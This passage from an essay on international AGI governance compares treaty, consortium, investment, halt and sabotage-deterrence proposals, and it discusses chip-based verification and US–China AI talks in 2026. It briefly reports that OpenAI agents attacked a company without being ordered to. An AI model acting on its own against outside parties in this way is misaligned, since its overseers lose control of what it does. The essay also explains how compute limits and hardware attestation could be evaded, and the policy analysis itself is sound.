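China could join MacAskill's project if it paid for its shares and kept the rules, and keeping it out would take a major decision. But it would not be a founder, and it would own only 23 percent even if it bought every share on sale. If it bought 10 percent, it would get 10 percent of the profits while the United States got 52 percent. By Grieco's formula for relative gains, that would be worth 10 − 42k to China, where k is how much China minds the gap relative to how much it values its own gain. If k were a quarter or more, joining would have negative value for China.

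China would have to weigh this against staying out and losing AI-related trade. That loss would hurt many countries badly, but China already does without the best American chips; the most advanced one it can buy is Nvidia's H200. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks Chinese chips are many years behind. If so, the threat of losing trade still has some force, but it will weaken each year.

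An alliance that left China out could make a race worse. MacAskill expects such an alliance to have a longer lead than any one country, which would let it pause for a few months at a dangerous moment, and he would accept AGI arriving sooner in exchange. But China would first see nine rivals paying for training runs up to ten times larger than before. Stafford and colleagues found that a capable follower has a reason to cut safety and gamble if it fears the leader's success, and China is a capable follower. The longer lead would help only if the alliance used it to slow down, and China could not count on that.

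*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from July 2026, avoids this problem by starting with the two rivals, the United States and China, which would make a deal on AI and develop it through a consortium. The plan's weak point is that it lacks procedures for making decisions. In a partnership of two equals, every vote is either unanimous or tied, so much depends on what happens after a tie. Either country can hold up the other if development stops until both agree that the next step is safe, but if it continues until both agree to stop, the less careful country sets the pace.

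Vague terms cause trouble even between governments that mean well, as Truman and Attlee found after 1945. A defender of the plan could answer that two governments able to make such a deal could also agree on how to run it, and that voting rules do not bind great powers anyway. The Quebec Agreement did not stop Congress from ending nuclear cooperation with Britain. But a disagreement about whether an AI was safe enough to use would be harder to settle than the postwar dispute, because the evidence would be technical and both countries would have a lot of money at stake.

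### Leaving the work to companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposed that one or more companies should develop AGI, with shares that people and governments anywhere could buy. The host country would regulate these companies as it does other companies, and would give foreign shareholders stronger legal protection. He argues that this is less fair than an ideal international project but much easier to arrange, since the companies, the stock markets and most of the law already exist.

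Widely held shares could also make a race safer. In the earlier example from *Racing to the Precipice*, which Bostrom co-wrote, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If people in the losing country owned enough shares in the winner to halve the enmity between the two sides, the leader would choose 0.8 instead.

This works to the extent that the rivals care about money. A Chinese pension fund with shares in an American company would get its dividends, but the Chinese government would have no say over what the American army did with the company's AI. The host country could also seize the shares in a crisis, when they would matter most. And the United States restricts investment between the two countries in sensitive technology, so it would first have to loosen rules it made for security reasons. The proposal is more promising for the many countries that fear missing out on the profits than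 for a rival that fears losing a war.

### A halt, or a threat of sabotage

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, want governments to stop its development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. This limit is one thousandth of MacAskill's, and probably about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Members would also register any group of chips at least as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and ban research that made advanced AI easier to build. The halt would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely.

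Members of MIRI's treaty would have to agree that the danger is very great, but not on how to divide control or profits, since nobody would be building anything. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states pause only when they think losing control would do much more harm than winning would do good. A government that doubts this would see the treaty as an enormous sacrifice, and the treaty needs nearly every capable country to join.

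Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. The sabotage could escalate from covert cyberattacks on a training run to the bombing of data centres. They rely on this threat, rather than a treaty, to prevent a race for dominance, and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think the great powers are already in this position and want to make it more stable, for example by building data centres away from cities and making clear what would provoke an attack.

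Such a threat deters only if the other side believes it. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival became dominant, and it thinks the rival's project has a chance q of succeeding. Sabotage would halve that chance but bring retaliation, a loss of 30. The state's expected loss is 100q if it waits and 30 + 50q if it sabotages the project, so it should choose sabotage only if q is above 0.6. If the loss from retaliation would be 50, it should never choose sabotage.

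These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a state would have to judge a training run from incomplete intelligence, perhaps before the developers knew what the model could do. A state that waited to be sure might act too late, but one that attacked early might start a war over a project that was going to fail. The threat of attack might work better for enforcing an agreement, since the agreement could define what counts as going too far.

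| Proposal | Who is inside | Who decides | What happens to outsiders | Does China join? | What someone must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | European states and close partners | Member states | They carry on as before | Not at first | Nothing outside the laboratory |
| Intelsat for AGI | The US and eight allies, then others | The US on most questions, two thirds on major ones | Benefits if they keep to the limit, no AI trade if they break it | Invited, but not as a founder | That nobody exceeds 10²⁷ operations without approval |
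| Plan A | The US and China, through a consortium | No set procedure | The two powers would have to restrain them | Yes, from the start | That neither country breaks the deal at home |
| Open Global Investment | Companies and their shareholders | Company boards, under the host country's law | They can buy shares | As an investor, if the host allows it | Mainly that companies obey regulators |
| MIRI's halt | The US, China and as many others as possible | The treaty's members | Members put pressure on them to stop | It has to | That nobody exceeds 10²⁴ operations, hides chips or does banned research |
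| Threat of sabotage | Nobody | Each state for itself | Any state may be a target | As one of the powers making threats | How close a rival is to dominance, through spying |

### What can inspectors check?

AI software is easy to copy and hide, so most plans for verification concentrate on chips. An H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in a typical large training run. A cheat would need about 320,000 of them to reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ operations in three months, and they would use roughly 450 megawatts of electricity, as much as a fair-sized city. Reaching MIRI's limit in the same time would take only 320 chips, which would use less than half a megawatt and fit in an ordinary building. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach it, which is why MIRI's treaty starts registration at that number.

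States can already find the largest data centres without anyone's permission. Satellite images show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and Epoch AI publishes estimates of the centres' size based on them. The supply of chips is also unusually easy to monitor, because a few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

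But no international register of chips exists, and companies have sold millions without tracking where they went. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The highest estimate would barely be enough to break MacAskill's limit in three months, but the lowest is about 30 times what a cheat would need to break MIRI's.

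The time a chip takes to answer a message can help show where it is. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds, a round trip, must be less than 500 kilometres away. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for customers that uses such delays. The software could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia was in China, but not what the chip was doing.

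To find out what a chip is doing, inspectors would need technology that has mostly been designed but not built. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method. Chips would regularly record a kind of fingerprint of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a full account of each training run. Inspectors would take the records from a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check the account. If a secret run used 1 percent of a country's registered chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time.

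Inspectors would therefore not have to look at everything, provided they knew where all the chips were. They would also learn less about the model than if they examined it directly, which matters because inspectors who can see a rival's weights may be able to steal them. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is less severe if inspectors can check a fingerprint instead of touring the laboratory.

No government uses such a system. Some current chips can produce a signed statement of what software they are running, but engineers designed this feature to protect customers from hackers, and researchers have defeated similar protections with cheap equipment once they could open the server. A state that wanted to cheat would own the building and could take as long as it liked. Inspectors would need casings that show whether anyone has opened them, and for AI chips these exist only as designs and early prototypes.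 Training is also getting harder to tell from ordinary use, because developers now train models partly on answers the models have generated, and a chip does much the same work whether those answers go to a customer or into the next round of training.

### Better algorithms

A limit on computing power also weakens as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had fallen roughly threefold each year. If this continued for six years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁷ operations using about one seven-hundredth of the computing power. A developer violating the limit would then need about 440 chips for three months, instead of 320,000 today.

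MacAskill would let his organisation change its limit over time. To hold capabilities steady, it would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. MIRI's treaty would also restrict research. Published papers and large research groups are easy enough to monitor, but a few people working on paper are not. A government can also hide a lot of forbidden research in civilian institutes, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme.

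Limits on chips would still slow algorithmic progress, because researchers usually have to test new algorithms in large experiments to learn which ones work. The estimate of a threefold gain comes from years in which companies were steadily increasing their spending on experiments, so progress would probably be slower under a strict limit, though nobody knows by how much. The safest conclusion is that controls on chips could delay a determined cheat for some years but not indefinitely, and that negotiators should plan how to use that time.

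### Verification and shared interests

If all these technical problems were solved, each government could see whether the other was keeping to a limit, but it would not necessarily want one. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only if the other side will punish the violations it detects.

Both governments have some reason to want a limit, because an AI that nobody can control would harm the United States and China alike. The more likely they think this is, the more they gain from verifying each other's compliance, and the closer they come to an assurance game. Their interest in a limit could also change faster than engineers can build equipment. If a serious accident persuaded both governments to slow down next year, most of the tools for verifying an agreement would not exist. The United States and the Soviet Union tested their verification instruments together in 1988, two years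 before the treaty that depended on them came into force. American and Chinese engineers could do the same with instruments for chips without either government promising to limit anything.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments are so far only exchanging information, the least demanding form of cooperation. The American side calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He uses the term for AI in general, so the talks are not specifically about AI that surpasses people.

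Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that China and the US held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September. It was the first under the trade mechanism, because Biden administration officials had already met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the September talks, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN.

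Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September. The next day the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another round by November, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the announcement, which also says the two countries agreed to use Trump's term, "Super Intelligence". Beijing was cooler about the term. Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* quotes a Chinese spokesperson as saying that China respects the American side's choice of wording.

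In the official Chinese account of the summit, Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against one another, and should together prevent the misuse of AI. Trump agrees that they should talk and cooperate more. But Al Bayan reports that Trump told reporters China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, and that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject. A president who sees a limit on AI as a Chinese attempt to catch up is thinking about relative gains, and will be hard to interest in a joint project. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

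The incident channel could still be useful. In July OpenAI's agents attacked an American company without anyone ordering them to. If they had attacked a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the American government was behind it, and an early call might have prevented a dangerous mistake. But the arrangements were still vague on 17 November, with the next round of talks due that month. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

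On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the American commerce department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

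Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that AI makes. He then described the pledge more narrowly, as a rule that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A targeting system that picks out a single vehicle might break the first version but not the second.

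The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military pledge. It reports that Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control". The omission does not contradict Bessent, since short official summaries leave many things out. But when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments announced it. It would be unwise to rely on the newer and much broader pledge until China confirms it.

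Trump's remarks also leave open how far the United States would cooperate with China on AI. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). The same day he told the summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, 2026, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*). Back in Washington, he said that "whoever wins SI wins", but also that the two countries could work on safeguards together.

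China talks more about cooperation. Xi has offered developing countries help with AI and said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He has not offered to put Chinese laboratories under shared control or to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, so his position has not yet required China to give anything up.

UDN reported that the two governments had set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi also plan to meet in Miami in mid-December. The officials could make real progress without discussing limits, by naming an office on each side to answer the incident channel and listing the kinds of incident that require a call.
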